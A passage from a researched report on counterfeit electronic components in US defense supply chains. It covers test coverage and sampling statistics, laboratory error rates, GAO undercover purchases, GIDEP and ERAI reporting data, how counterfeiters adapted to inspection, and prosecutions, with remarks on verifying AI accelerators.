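|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanding marks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Re-tinned leads | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
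| Wrong die | 0% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Missing bond wire | 0% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Corroded die surface | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the wrong die, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. The unweighted average of the last column is 59 percent. Under the moderate tier's 65 percent target, re-tinned leads are under-covered and corrosion is not covered. If sanding marks were five times as common as each of the other defects, the weighted coverage would be 68 percent with the same tests.

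Suppose the laboratory also opens some packages, with a confidence of 80 percent for a wrong die and 90 percent for corrosion. The plain average rises to 82 percent, but re-tinned leads are still at 50 percent, so the customer needs the lists of weak spots as well as the average.

CALCE analyzes two real test plans for complex chips in the low tier. In the longer plan, a general external inspection gives 17.6 percent coverage, and detailed visual inspection raises it to 41.3 percent. The two solvent tests together add barely one point. X-ray fluorescence brings the total to 44.1 percent, and X-ray imaging brings it to 54.3 percent. The shorter plan omits X-ray fluorescence and the solvent test of the printing but still reaches 52.6 percent. Neither plan includes an electrical test, so a chip that doesn't work could pass both.

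The chance of catching a fake depends on how many defects it has and whether the test plan covers them, so 54 percent coverage does not mean a 54 percent chance of detection. The plan will almost certainly catch a clumsy fake with ten visible defects, but it will always miss a careful clone whose only defects are ones it doesn't cover.

The formula also assumes that the tests miss counterfeits independently of one another. That is doubtful when two tests look for traces of the same sanding, because a counterfeiter skilled enough to fool one may well fool both. The confidence figures are also questionable because they came from a consensus of the standards committee. In 2022 Azarian, who chaired the committee, still listed unbiased data on how well the tests work as one of the field's needs.

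Auburn University's *CVAT*, a web tool developed with Army funding, is meant to improve on the experts' estimates by combining them with results from laboratories that tested comparable samples. It then searches for the set of tests with the best coverage within a given budget and time. SAE's method includes a similar search for every tier except the critical one.

The results vary much more by counterfeit type than the averages do. For CALCE's longer low-tier plan, type coverage is about 53 percent for recycled parts and 52 percent for remarked ones, but 4.6 percent for clones and 1.4 percent for overproduced parts. A plan that opens packages and runs electrical tests should do better on clones. Overproduced chips are harder to detect because they may have no physical defect, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to count AI accelerators. Azarian reported in 2022 that the committee was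 removing type coverage from the standard.

The coverage figures leave out tampered parts. Azarian notes that an attacker might alter only the impurities that control how the silicon conducts, or thin a single connection. Azarian adds that a tampered chip must pass the usual factory tests to be useful to the attacker. The committee was developing a method called netlist assurance, in which analysts recover the circuit from the physical chip and search it for hidden functions.

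### How many chips to test

Most of these tests cover only a sample of the lot. For lots of more than 200 chips, CALCE lists sample sizes of 119 for detailed visual inspection, 116 for electrical tests, 45 for X-ray imaging and acoustic microscopy, and 3 for fluorescence tests of the leads, solvent tests and opening the package. Smaller lots have a separate sampling plan. The whole lot fails if any chip is suspect.

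Suppose a lot of 1,000 chips contains 20 counterfeits and the laboratory picks 30 at random. The chance that the first chip is genuine is 980 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 979 in 999, and so on down to 951 in 971 for the thirtieth. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives about a 54 percent chance that every chip in the sample is genuine, which leaves about a 46 percent chance that the sample contains at least one counterfeit.

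That assumes the test detects every counterfeit the laboratory examines. If it detects 80 percent of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 39 percent, and the laboratory would pass this lot about three times in five.

The table shows the chance of detecting at least one counterfeit in other samples from a lot of 1,000. The first figure in each cell is for a perfect test and the second for one that recognizes 80 percent of counterfeits.

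| Chips tested | 5 counterfeits in the lot | 20 counterfeits | 100 counterfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% / 1.2% | 6% / 5% | 27% / 22% |
| 30 | 14% / 11% | 46% / 39% | 96% / 92% |
| 45 | 21% / 17% | 61% / 52% | 99% / 98% |
| 119 | 47% / 39% | 92% / 87% | over 99.9% / over 99.9% |

When a lot contains few counterfeits, testing more chips helps much more than using a better test. If there are 20 counterfeits in the lot, testing 119 chips instead of 30 with a perfect test doubles the chance of finding at least one. Replacing a test that detects 80 percent of counterfeits with a perfect one, while still testing 30 chips, raises that chance by only seven percentage points.

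The standard's larger samples can detect a smaller share of counterfeits. In a large lot, a perfect test on 45 chips has about a 90 percent chance of finding a counterfeit if 5 percent of the lot is fake, and testing 116 chips gives about the same chance if 2 percent is fake. With three chips, more than half the lot would have to be fake to give that chance. Opening three packages therefore works well for exposing a lot that is entirely fake but poorly for finding a few fakes among genuine chips.

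However, the laboratory can pick those three chips because they look different from the rest, rather than at random, as long as it records how it chose them, according to PJLA's checklist. Since an inspector has already looked at every chip in the lot, the laboratory can test the three most suspicious ones. That should considerably improve the odds of catching a fake, unless the counterfeiter has made the fakes look just like the other chips.

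### How well laboratories do

A coverage figure also holds only if the laboratory performs the tests properly. One way to check is a round robin, in which several laboratories test the same components and the organizer compares their answers. Foster (2022), who manages work on obsolete parts at the Defense Logistics Agency, summarizes several of these exercises in an abstract for the *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium 2022*. In them, rates of false positives or false negatives reached 64 percent and were typically above 10 percent.

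A false negative puts a counterfeit into equipment, while a false positive can delay a repair by months or years if the part is out of production. Foster also found that accuracy was related to staff turnover, which suggests that much of the skill belongs to individual inspectors. Results improved from year to year as the organizers gave each laboratory feedback. Training therefore probably helps, although the laboratories may also have become better at this kind of exercise.

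The most careful comparison of test methods came from a pilot that Congress ordered to try machine vision on parts for weapon systems. *Machine Vision Pilot (MVP) and Microelectronic Authenticity and Security, Evaluation and Research*, by Azarian, Das and Campbell, describes the pilot, which CALCE ran for the Defense Microelectronics Activity, the Pentagon's center for chip technology. It compared standard laboratory tests with automated image analysis and with side-channel methods, which look for a chip's characteristic electrical or electromagnetic behavior.

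Richman (2022), in an abstract for the same *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium 2022*, describes the study's design. The study ran from 2019 to December 2020 and used genuine and counterfeit examples of eleven kinds of chip. The laboratories didn't know which were which. They ran AS6171 tests on five of the kinds and reported substantially different defects. Even so, Richman concluded that the standard's methods worked on remarked, recycled and cloned parts as long as laboratories followed them. Visual inspection was particularly effective on all five kinds.

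*Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods* (Richman, Azarian and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results from one test laboratory and describes them as the first quantitative data on how individual counterfeit tests perform. The tests again detected the remarked and cloned parts. But two of the cloned types had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected. The laboratory caught these clones partly because their makers had been careless, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect clones made by a better-funded counterfeiter.

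### Electrical signatures and machine learning

Side-channel methods could reduce the dependence on visual inspection. *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis* (Richman, 2026) describes one that is fairly simple to set up. An instrument applies a continuously varying voltage to the chip, such as a wave between 0 and 3.5 volts, and records the response. Software then breaks the response down into its frequencies. Chips with the same circuit and manufacturing process should produce similar patterns, so one with a different die will tend to stand out. Because the test is quick and leaves the chip intact, it is practical to test the whole lot, which avoids the sampling problem.

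The Defense Microelectronics Activity study included three such systems, and Richman's dissertation gives their overall accuracy as 97 percent. The system from Sandia National Laboratories made no errors. The results don't allow a fair ranking, because each laboratory received a different set of chips. The study also doesn't show how the systems would perform in routine use.

When fakes are rare, a screening system that is 97 percent accurate may still flag more genuine chips than fakes. Suppose it misclassifies 3 percent of genuine chips and 3 percent of fakes, and screens a lot of 1,000 chips that includes 20 counterfeits. It would flag about 19 fakes and 29 genuine chips. These results would help inspectors choose which packages to open, but they would be poor grounds for accusing a seller.

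Richman's own experiments on detecting counterfeits used logic gates, flip-flops and amplifiers, all very simple chips by today's standards. In place of counterfeits, they used genuine parts from other manufacturers or with other specifications. Many earlier systems fed the whole frequency pattern into a statistical procedure that finds the largest differences in a particular batch, but those differences can change with the next batch. Richman instead measured a fixed set of features and found that they separated the chips more accurately and repeatably. The same method detected several stages of wear in chips exposed to heat and voltage, so it might help identify recycled parts.

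Other groups are working on similar methods. *Electronics authentication using electrical measurements and machine learning* (Carta, Urru and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on ordinary electrical measurements to identify fake amplifiers without opening them. *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification* (Chuang, Lai and Griffith of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025) describes a system under development that sends radio signals into a chip and classifies the response. The system is intended to have a low cost and a high interception rate. *Power Spectrum Analysis-Based Counterfeit Screening* (Richman, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial instrument with general laboratory equipment. This comparison matters because laboratories would struggle to share a signature that changes with the equipment.

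Automated inspection of photographs faces a different problem because researchers have few large collections of images of confirmed counterfeits to train on. The image systems in the Defense Microelectronics Activity study avoided this problem by matching each chip to an earlier record of the same chip. They correctly identified parts that were already registered but, according to Richman's 2022 abstract, needed further development. This approach could suit AI accelerators, which are expensive enough to justify registering individually, but the manufacturer would have to record each chip before it leaves a trusted chain of custody.

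## How much counterfeiting the checks have found

Defense buyers and laboratories have been looking for fakes for more than fifteen years, but apparently nobody has measured what share of military chips is counterfeit. The main evidence is a set of undercover purchases and two databases in which companies and agencies report suspect parts.

### The undercover purchases

Federal investigators began shopping for military chips online in August 2011, at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how they invented a company, with a fictitious owner and employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. The company applied to three online platforms where vendors sell hard-to-find parts. None of the platforms contacted the company's references. One admitted the company without receiving all the documents the platform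 had requested, another admitted it after receiving the documents and some made-up business references, and the third refused.

The committee supplied four real part numbers, for an amplifier, a signal switch, a voltage regulator and a memory chip, all of which the military uses in its weapons. It also supplied three invalid numbers. The investigators placed 16 orders and always asked for new parts in their original packaging.

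| What the investigators ordered | Orders | Could an honest seller have filled them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete or rare parts, under real part numbers | 7 | Yes | All 7 suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers, with a date code later than the end of production | 5 | No | All 5 suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that don't exist | 4 | No | Parts arrived for all 4; not tested |

Across both platforms, 396 vendors responded, 334 of them in China and 25 in the United States. For each order, the investigators chose the first of the cheapest vendors to provide enough information to make a purchase. The 16 orders went to 13 vendors, all in China.

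SMT Corp., an independent laboratory, tested the 12 lots with real part numbers. The strongest verdict it gives is "suspect counterfeit". All 12 lots failed visual inspection, but 11 passed a test of whether their leads would take solder. On one lot of signal switches, a strong solvent uncovered another manufacturer's name and part number. The laboratory opened two memory chips from another lot and found a competitor's dies, one with a 1986 copyright mark and the other with a 1992 mark. Three lots passed the die examination. In one of these, the dies matched the authentic part, but the packages had a 2007 date code, and the manufacturer had last shipped the part in 2003.

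The invalid part numbers were real ones with changes to the portion that specifies performance. Forty vendors, all in China, offered to supply them. GAO suggests that the vendors may have ignored the altered portion, which would be careless but not necessarily dishonest. But a vendor that relabels chips can also print any number the customer asks for. The investigators then requested a number that wasn't based on any real part, and one vendor offered to supply that too. The investigators didn't buy it, but the offer is hard to explain as a misreading.

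All 16 of GAO's purchases had bad results, but GAO warns against using the results to infer how widespread counterfeiting is. Nine of the orders were ones no honest seller could have filled, so they mostly tested whether dishonest sellers would respond. The other seven are better evidence, but they were for scarce parts from the cheapest vendors. Even if they had been a random sample of such offers, a true counterfeit rate of 65 percent would produce seven counterfeits out of seven about one time in 20. The results do show that buying a scarce part from the cheapest vendor on one of these platforms was very risky.

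### How a GIDEP report works

GIDEP began with the ballistic missile programs of 1958, according to its own timeline. Some reports in its database concern counterfeits, and others concern genuine parts that don't meet their specifications, which GIDEP calls nonconforming.

A contractor whose laboratory finds signs of relabeling has 60 days to file a report with GIDEP. *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* (Livingston, 2013) lists what the report should include: the company whose part was faked, the part number, the lot and date codes, the evidence and the supplier. GIDEP's staff review each report individually, and the supplier can respond before it is released. Other participants can then download the report and check their stock and pending orders, but the warning helps only if it arrives before they install the parts.

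### The 2016 count

GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counted 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 through 2015. The yearly total fell by 84 percent over the period, but the drop looks much less impressive when the reports are broken down by who filed them.

| Fiscal year | Independent distributors and test laboratories | Equipment manufacturers | All others | Total |
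|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 224 | 27 | 10 | 261 |
| 2012 | 15 | 76 | 35 | 126 |
| 2013 | 16 | 26 | 10 | 52 |
| 2014 | 10 | 25 | 9 | 44 |
| 2015 | 14 | 24 | 5 | 43 |

Early in fiscal 2011 GIDEP ran an amnesty that let companies report a part without naming the supplier. Defense officials told the auditors that this brought in a temporary burst of reports, mostly from distributors that have filed few since. Attention from Congress also prompted contractors to search their inventories for old fakes, which probably explains the equipment manufacturers' peak in 2012. The manufacturers' count for 2015 is almost the same as for 2011.

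Five companies filed 43 percent of the reports over the five years. Three distributors filed 103, and two equipment manufacturers filed 122. If one of these companies changed its reporting policy, the national total could change noticeably.

GAO found that nobody at the Defense Department checked whether its agencies were filing reports with GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, filed nine in five years. The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed none and said they relied on their contractors to do it. A separate Navy-run database of defective parts held 268 reports labeled as suspect counterfeits, and only 10 had clearly reached GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency was responsible for deciding whether to pass on 148 of the 268, and GAO could find only one that it had passed on. Some of these suspicions soon proved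 wrong, but officials acknowledged that others belonged in GIDEP.

Agencies and contractors also had no common standard for how much evidence a report needed. One contractor filed as soon as it had any indication of a counterfeit. The Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, scored the evidence and filed once the score passed a threshold, usually within a month. The Defense Logistics Agency first reported a suspect part only as nonconforming, in a notice that companies couldn't see, and then waited for a criminal investigation to confirm the part was counterfeit, which could take five to seven years. Some officials worried that earlier warnings would jeopardize the investigations, but the department's criminal investigators said such conflicts were uncommon. Some contractors feared lawsuits from suppliers despite the legal protection in Section 818.

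The third fault was that agencies kept industry from seeing 29 of their 43 reports. Companies made 96 percent of downloads of counterfeit reports, so the most active readers couldn't see most of the agencies' reports.

The Defense Department agreed to fix the reporting problems and planned to issue an instruction in fiscal 2017, but did not issue one until August 2022. The instruction assigns responsibility for oversight, refers staff to other guidance on when a part counts as suspect, and covers when to restrict access. In December 2016, the Defense Contract Management Agency expanded its guidance for assessing contractors' detection systems. GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. This shows that the department wrote the guidance, but not that agencies report more of what they find.

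### Counts since 2015

GAO's figures appear to be the latest detailed public breakdown of GIDEP's counterfeit reports. In Defense News' *Fake parts a Pentagon supply chain problem hiding in plain sight* (2022), GIDEP's manager, Jim Stein, said that counterfeits had become more numerous and sophisticated over two decades and that vendors had also become more vigilant. He evidently didn't think the drop in reports after 2011 meant the problem was going away.

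More recent numbers come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of bad electronic parts from around the world and keeps the reporters' names confidential. It received over 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeits from 2011 through 2015, more than seven times GIDEP's total. ERAI also covers commercial trade, so some of these reports may have been outside GIDEP's scope, but ERAI and government officials attributed the gap mainly to the anonymity ERAI gives reporters.

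ERAI counted 768 suspect and nonconforming parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024, the highest since 2015, according to SemiMedia's *Suspected counterfeit chip cases rise 25% in 2024, ERAI report shows* (2025). ERAI's totals give a rise of 34 percent, not the 25 percent in SemiMedia's title. Most of the rise came from one batch of 248 cooling fans that the US government reported in May 2024. The fans made up almost a quarter of the year's count, according to ERAI's *2024 Annual Report*.

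Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 reported parts for 2025, down 29.1 percent, or 7.4 percent if the fans are excluded. About 69 percent of the parts were suspect counterfeits. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80 percent of the reports, and equipment manufacturers supplied less than 1 percent. About 36 percent of the parts were still in production, far below the "vast majority" that DSIAC, the Defense Department's information center, gives for the in-production share of counterfeits in general.

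Worldwide chip sales rose about 26 percent in 2025 while the number of reported parts fell. Akhoundov suggests this may be because about 35 percent of the growth came from advanced AI components, which are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and tightly regulated. That is plausible for clones, but complexity wouldn't stop someone from selling a worn accelerator as new. Brands that appeared in ERAI's reports for the first time in 2025 include the server maker Super Micro and the connector maker Omnetics. Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made. It could spot this only because it knew its own production total, and an AI chip company could make the same comparison.

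Two recent audits by the Defense Department's inspector general cover defective parts in general, and neither estimates how many were counterfeit. DoD OIG's *Audit of Air Force Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2024) found that the Air Force couldn't show it had recovered anything from contractors for 77 defective parts worth about $500,000. DoD OIG's *Audit of Navy Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2026) examined a nonstatistical sample of 1,649 defective parts. The Navy had searched its stock for more defective parts, or had a good reason not to, for 20 of the 21 types of item. The exception was a helicopter starter motor with a pin in the wrong position, which made it defective but not counterfeit.

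### Why reports don't measure prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all parts that are counterfeit. The number of reports depends on three other things as well:

reports = parts bought × share that is counterfeit × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Suppose buyers get 100,000 chips from brokers in a year and 1 percent are fake. Inspectors catch half of the 1,000 fakes, and the other 500 go into equipment. Companies report a fifth of the fakes they catch, which makes 100 reports if each covers one chip. The next year, they file only 50 reports. The table gives three possible reasons, each with everything else unchanged.

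| What changed | Reports | Fakes that inspectors miss |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many chips are fake | 50 | 250 |
| Companies report half as often | 50 | 500 |
| The fakes improve, and inspectors catch a quarter of them | 50 | 750 |

Reports fall equally in every case, but the number of missed fakes halves in the first case and rises by half in the last. Buyers would also get the first row's result if they bought half as many chips from brokers, even if the brokers' stock had not improved.

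The Department of Energy's *Suspect/Counterfeit Items Reporting Data* (2025) counts 924 reports between January 2004 and July 2025, for items from bolts to chips. The yearly number fell from 84 in fiscal 2011 to 15 in fiscal 2015, and GIDEP reports fell by nearly the same percentage over those years. But in 2011 the department had clarified that its sites needn't report items they caught on delivery, so a site that improved its inspection of deliveries would have reported fewer fakes, however many it received. Reports stayed low from 2017 to 2020, while a supplier was bribing a procurement officer to win contracts. Some of that supplier's transistors, which the department later identified as suspect counterfeits, caught fire and caused more than $1.8 million in damage.

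Federal seizures of counterfeit goods rose from 7,255 in fiscal 2004 to a peak of 34,143 in fiscal 2017. The Department of Energy cites these figures as evidence that the threat is growing exponentially, but they don't show that, since the series peaked in 2017. Seizures also depend on how hard officials look, and counts of intercepted AI chips have the same weakness as a measure of smuggling.

A part can remain "suspect" for years. Air Force pilot David Schmitz died in June 2020 when his ejection seat malfunctioned and his parachute didn't open. The Air Force Research Laboratory found up to ten suspect transistors and chips in the seat but said it needed more analysis to establish whether they were counterfeit. Defense News reported in December 2022 that Schmitz's widow was suing three contractors, partly to find out whether the parts were counterfeit.

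### The study that would settle it

To measure prevalence, the Defense Department would have to draw a random sample from the chips it actually receives, with separate samples for authorized distributors, approved brokers and everyone else. It would mix in chips that it knew to be genuine or fake and send them all to several laboratories without saying which were which. The results for the known chips would reveal each laboratory's error rates, and the department could use them to correct the rest:

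true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, if a laboratory flags 12 percent of the sample, and its test catches 80 percent of fakes but also flags 10 percent of genuine chips, the true share of fakes is about 3 percent. The uncorrected estimate would be about four times the true share. The sample need not be very large. If a perfect test found no fakes among 300 randomly chosen chips from one type of seller, the department could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of that seller type's chips were counterfeit. Repeating the study every few years would show whether the rules were working.

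No such study appears to have been published. The Defense Logistics Agency tests some random samples of its stock, but it combines the results with those from tests of suspicious vendors and doesn't label the failures as counterfeits. In 2015 it began a pilot, sharing inventory information with the original manufacturers to identify fakes. Congress ordered a study, due from the Navy's Crane laboratory in 2017, of how far counterfeits had caused failures in equipment already in service. That study would measure harm and leave out fakes that still work. GAO noted in 2016 that the Defense Department and NASA had yet to act on its earlier recommendation to track how often bad parts, including counterfeits, enter the supply chain.

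### Did the rules work?

Defense agencies and contractors told GAO in 2016 that they were finding fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. This explanation is plausible, because 88 percent of the suppliers named in GIDEP reports were independent distributors. The Defense Logistics Agency had cut its regular sources outside the authorized channels to two lists of 39 and 20 approved companies.

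The decline is hard to credit to the contract clauses, because reports had already fallen to 52 in fiscal 2013 and the department didn't impose the system clause until May 2014. Contractors may have changed their buying habits in anticipation after Congress passed the law in December 2011, but the end of the amnesty explains much of the early drop even if the market didn't change.

GIDEP reports declined, but Livingston, an engineer at the contractor BAE Systems, concluded in 2013 that ERAI's data for the same period didn't support the idea that the threat was receding. Companies had a reason not to report counterfeits, because being known to have received them carries a stigma. Senate investigators found about 1,800 cases from 2009 and 2010, but GIDEP received only 271 reports in those years. *Counterfeit Parts in the U.S. Department of Defense Supply Chain* (Sullivan and Wilson, 2016) likewise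 describes counterfeits as hard to identify and inconsistently reported.

The skeptics are right about the data, but that doesn't mean the rules failed. Unfamiliar vendors with the lowest prices on an internet platform filled the investigators' 16 orders, and a contractor that follows the sources clause will seldom buy from such vendors. This is a better reason to think the rules help than any fall in the number of reports.

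## How counterfeiters changed their methods in response to inspection

Counterfeiters know roughly what test laboratories look for, and since 2009 they have changed their products several times to get past common tests.

### Surfaces and solvents

For years, the usual quick check for a repainted chip was to wipe the top with acetone, which took the paint off. *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components*, by Hewett, an inspector who had worked on counterfeits since 2004, describes this as one of the first tools for judging whether a part was authentic.

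In July 2009 SMT Corp., which later tested GAO's undercover purchases, found that counterfeiters were using a coating that acetone didn't affect. It looked almost identical to a manufacturer's own finish, so an engineer who relied on an acetone wipe would have accepted the counterfeit chip.

Laboratories responded within months, according to Circuits Assembly's *New Techniques to ID Counterfeit ICs*, which Thomas Sharpe of SMT co-wrote. In September 2009 Honeywell Aerospace shared a test that used a heated solvent to remove the new coating, but the solvent could also strip the factory finish from most authentic chips. By early 2010 SMT had refined the test so that it left the finish intact on every authentic part the company tried. However, ultrasound images showed that the treatment damaged chips internally. SMT also began comparing ultrasound images of a chip's top and bottom, which match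 on a genuine part because the factory molds both surfaces from the same plastic at the same time.

Hewett prefers the simpler test of scraping the surface lightly with a blade to see whether it flakes. Hammond, in *Acetone to Test for Blacktopping Doesn't Always Work in Counterfeit Detection*, also recommends a blade, though the results are sometimes hard to read. Hammond used to chair the group behind AS6081, the standard for independent distributors.

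*Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain* (Sharpe, 2011), testimony to the Senate committee, describes two later changes. In June 2011 SMT Corporation reported that counterfeiters could remove markings without recoating the chip, so inspectors using a solvent or a blade would find no coating. In November it reported a similar process for ceramic packages. Inspectors then had to look more closely at the surface, and the slides SMT showed at the hearing (SMT Corporation, 2011) compare suspect and genuine surfaces at 5,000 times magnification.

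The dates come mostly from SMT, which sells tested parts and benefits when buyers worry about untested ones. Honeywell's response and accounts by Hewett and Hammond support the story about acetone. There is less evidence for the two changes in 2011.

These tests took years to reach the main testing standard, AS6171. SAE International published the part that covers the outside of a chip, *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection*, in October 2016. It had four methods, including surface analysis with an electron microscope, and named the brand of solvent that SMT had been using since early 2010. The 2017 revision, AS6171/2A, increased the number of methods to six. It separated the tests for remarking and resurfacing and added checks of weight and dimensions.

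ERAI's *SAE Releases "A" Revision to AS6171 Slash Sheet 2* describes a new weight check in which a laboratory weighs up to 22 chips and flags any that differ from the average by more than 20 percent. The check could expose a package with the wrong contents, but sanding probably removes too little material to trigger it. Some of the other changes look routine, so the revision is only weak evidence that counterfeiters had changed their methods.

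### Date codes, markings and paperwork

For the other signs, the change was gradual and the dates are less exact. Early counterfeits often had obvious mistakes. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026), a retrospective by the conference's chair, shows a chip with a date code that matched no authentic product and a microcontroller with no country of origin marked on it.

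An inspector can catch an impossible date code with little more than a datasheet. To catch a false but plausible one, Hewett also checks the code against the manufacturer's change notices, which record when a factory, logo or plating changed. X-ray fluorescence can also expose a false marking, for example by finding lead in a chip labeled lead-free.

Printed markings also became harder to judge by eye. Deisz (2013), in *AS6081*, argued that visual inspection caught only the most obvious counterfeits and that these became rarer as refurbishing improved. Deisz worked for Rochester Electronics, an authorized seller that competes with brokers, but DSIAC also reports that newer resurfacing is harder to see. Hewett recommends magnifying parts up to 200 times to find laser burns or mismatched letters, then opening the package to read the die. Reading the die may not expose a false temperature grade,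 because manufacturers often use the same die for different grades.

Visual inspection has held up better than Deisz's argument suggests, to judge by its results in the Defense Microelectronics Activity's blind study.

A used chip with a clean exterior is harder to detect. *Silicon Dating* (2020), which proposes estimating a chip's age from the wear on its transistors, points out that simple external tests miss recycled chips because the original manufacturer built them to the right specifications. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes the standard laboratory tests as costly, slow and poor at detection. Both papers promote alternatives, and the second paper's criticism seems too harsh given the blind study's results.

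Inspectors once learned a good deal from the packaging and documents that came with a shipment. Hewett still starts with the unopened box and scans the bar codes to check that they match the printed labels. But sellers can copy labels and edit test reports. ERAI's *Counterfeit Detection Strategies* (2012) warned of fake reports certifying parts as lead-free.

AS6171 makes an edited report easier to spot. The laboratory in charge must do the external visual inspection itself and put all results into one report, according to Azarian. A report without a visual inspection should therefore make the buyer suspicious, though the buyer would still be wise to get the report directly from the laboratory. Packaging has received less attention. According to Das, the 2017 revision dropped the requirement to photograph outer labels and bar codes, and a separate packaging standard was still in development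 in April 2026.

### Three prosecutions

The US government has prosecuted sellers at very different price levels. The values in the table are the government's own, and it calculated them differently in different cases.

| Case | Goods counted | Average value | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTech | 59,540 imported chips, $425,293 | About $7 | 38 months |
| PRB Logics | Over 9,000 chips sold, $894,218 | Just under $100 | 46 months |
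| Onur Aksoy | 1,156 seized network devices, over $7 million | About $6,000 | 78 months |

VisionTech Components, a broker in Florida, sold chips from China and Hong Kong to the Navy, defense contractors and others, marketing some as military-grade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison* (2011) puts VisionTech's receipts from counterfeits at about $15.8 million over three years, so the 59,540 chips were probably only part of the trade. Stephanie McCloskey, the administrator, knew that many customers had complained that their chips were counterfeit or didn't work, and she admitted to "willful blindness." In October 2011 she became the first person sentenced in federal court for trafficking in counterfeit chips. The owner, Shannon Wren, had pleaded not guilty and died that May.

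Rogelio Vasquez, who ran PRB Logics in California, bought remarked chips from China from 2009 to 2016. Some went through a subcontractor and a defense contractor into a classified Air Force weapon system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. After the investigation began in 2015, an undercover agent bought 106 counterfeits, eight of which Vasquez believed were for the B-1 bomber. Agents also seized 169,148 chips.

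Vasquez had a Chinese laboratory prepare two versions of its test reports, an accurate one and one without the visual inspection and marking tests. According to Snider's *Evaluating Risk*, Vasquez put the edited versions in shipments to get them through customs. The omitted results included failed acetone tests. So the acetone test still caught some fakes even after the better coatings appeared in 2009, and Vasquez had to hide the results.

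Onur Aksoy sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment through at least 19 companies and about 25 online storefronts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), the devices were typically older, cheaper models altered to look like new, better ones. The counterfeiters also worked around the electronic checks that Cisco had added to its products. Buyers included hospitals, schools and the military, which used some of the devices in systems supporting fighter jets. Many of the devices failed in use.

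Customs seized about 180 of Aksoy's shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters demanding that the sales stop. Aksoy answered at least two of them with forged documents and often reordered from the same supplier after a seizure. Agents didn't search Aksoy's warehouse until July 2021. Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution.

A smaller case connects counterfeiting with export controls. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* reports that federal agents arrested three Chinese nationals in December 2015 after an undercover agent bought 45 counterfeit Intel chips. One of the three, Jiang Guanghou Yan, had also asked the agent for 22 genuine military-grade chips to export illegally to China. When the agent said that someone would have to steal them from a Navy base, Yan offered fakes to put in their place,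 which would have hidden the theft from an inspector who only counted the chips.

### What a better fake costs, and a better test

Each new test costs the buyer money to run and the counterfeiter money to defeat. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of a counterfeiter's chips, and a better counterfeiting method would reduce that to 40 percent. The chance of selling each chip would rise from 20 to 60 percent, adding $20 in expected revenue for a $50 chip and $12,000 for a $30,000 AI accelerator.

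The table uses these figures and two more invented ones, $10,000 to test a lot of 100 chips and $500,000 to develop the improved method.

| | $50 chip | $30,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 100 genuine chips | $5,000 | $3 million |
| Cost of testing, as a share of that price | 200% | 0.3% |
| Value of three chips destroyed in testing | $150 | $90,000 |
| Fakes the counterfeiter must make to recover $500,000 | 25,000 | 42 |

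Buyers can afford to inspect expensive parts carefully, but high prices also give counterfeiters a reason to invest in much better fakes. Buyers pay to test every lot, while a counterfeiter can reuse a successful method until laboratories learn to detect it. Destroying accelerators is expensive, so buyers will prefer nondestructive tests, and at these prices they could afford to test every accelerator.

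Buyers of accelerators are probably better placed to spot a fake than buyers of $50 chips. An accelerator has to run demanding software soon after delivery, so fraudsters are more likely to sell a worn or lower-grade accelerator as a new or better one, much as Aksoy did with network equipment.

The price of the part matters less to a buyer who faces a large loss if it fails. ERAI's 2012 article gives an example from the consultancy DfR. A company buys a reel of 4,000 capacitors from a known broker and stands to lose $5 million if it can't deliver its product. With a 2 percent chance of counterfeits, the expected loss is $100,000, and DfR recommends spending between $10,000 and $100,000 on detection. This calculation assumes that the tests catch every counterfeit and that one bad reel would cost the full $5 million. Still, the example shows why a defense contractor may sensibly spend far more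 on testing a part than on buying it.

Many buyers spend nothing on tests, which helps explain why crude fakes like those GAO bought stayed on the market after better coatings appeared in 2009. On a visit to Shenzhen in 2008, Sharpe heard that local brokers and manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits at a 70 percent discount and accepted that up to 15 percent might not work. If this secondhand account is right, better tests would make no difference to those sales.

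### Do published standards teach counterfeiters?

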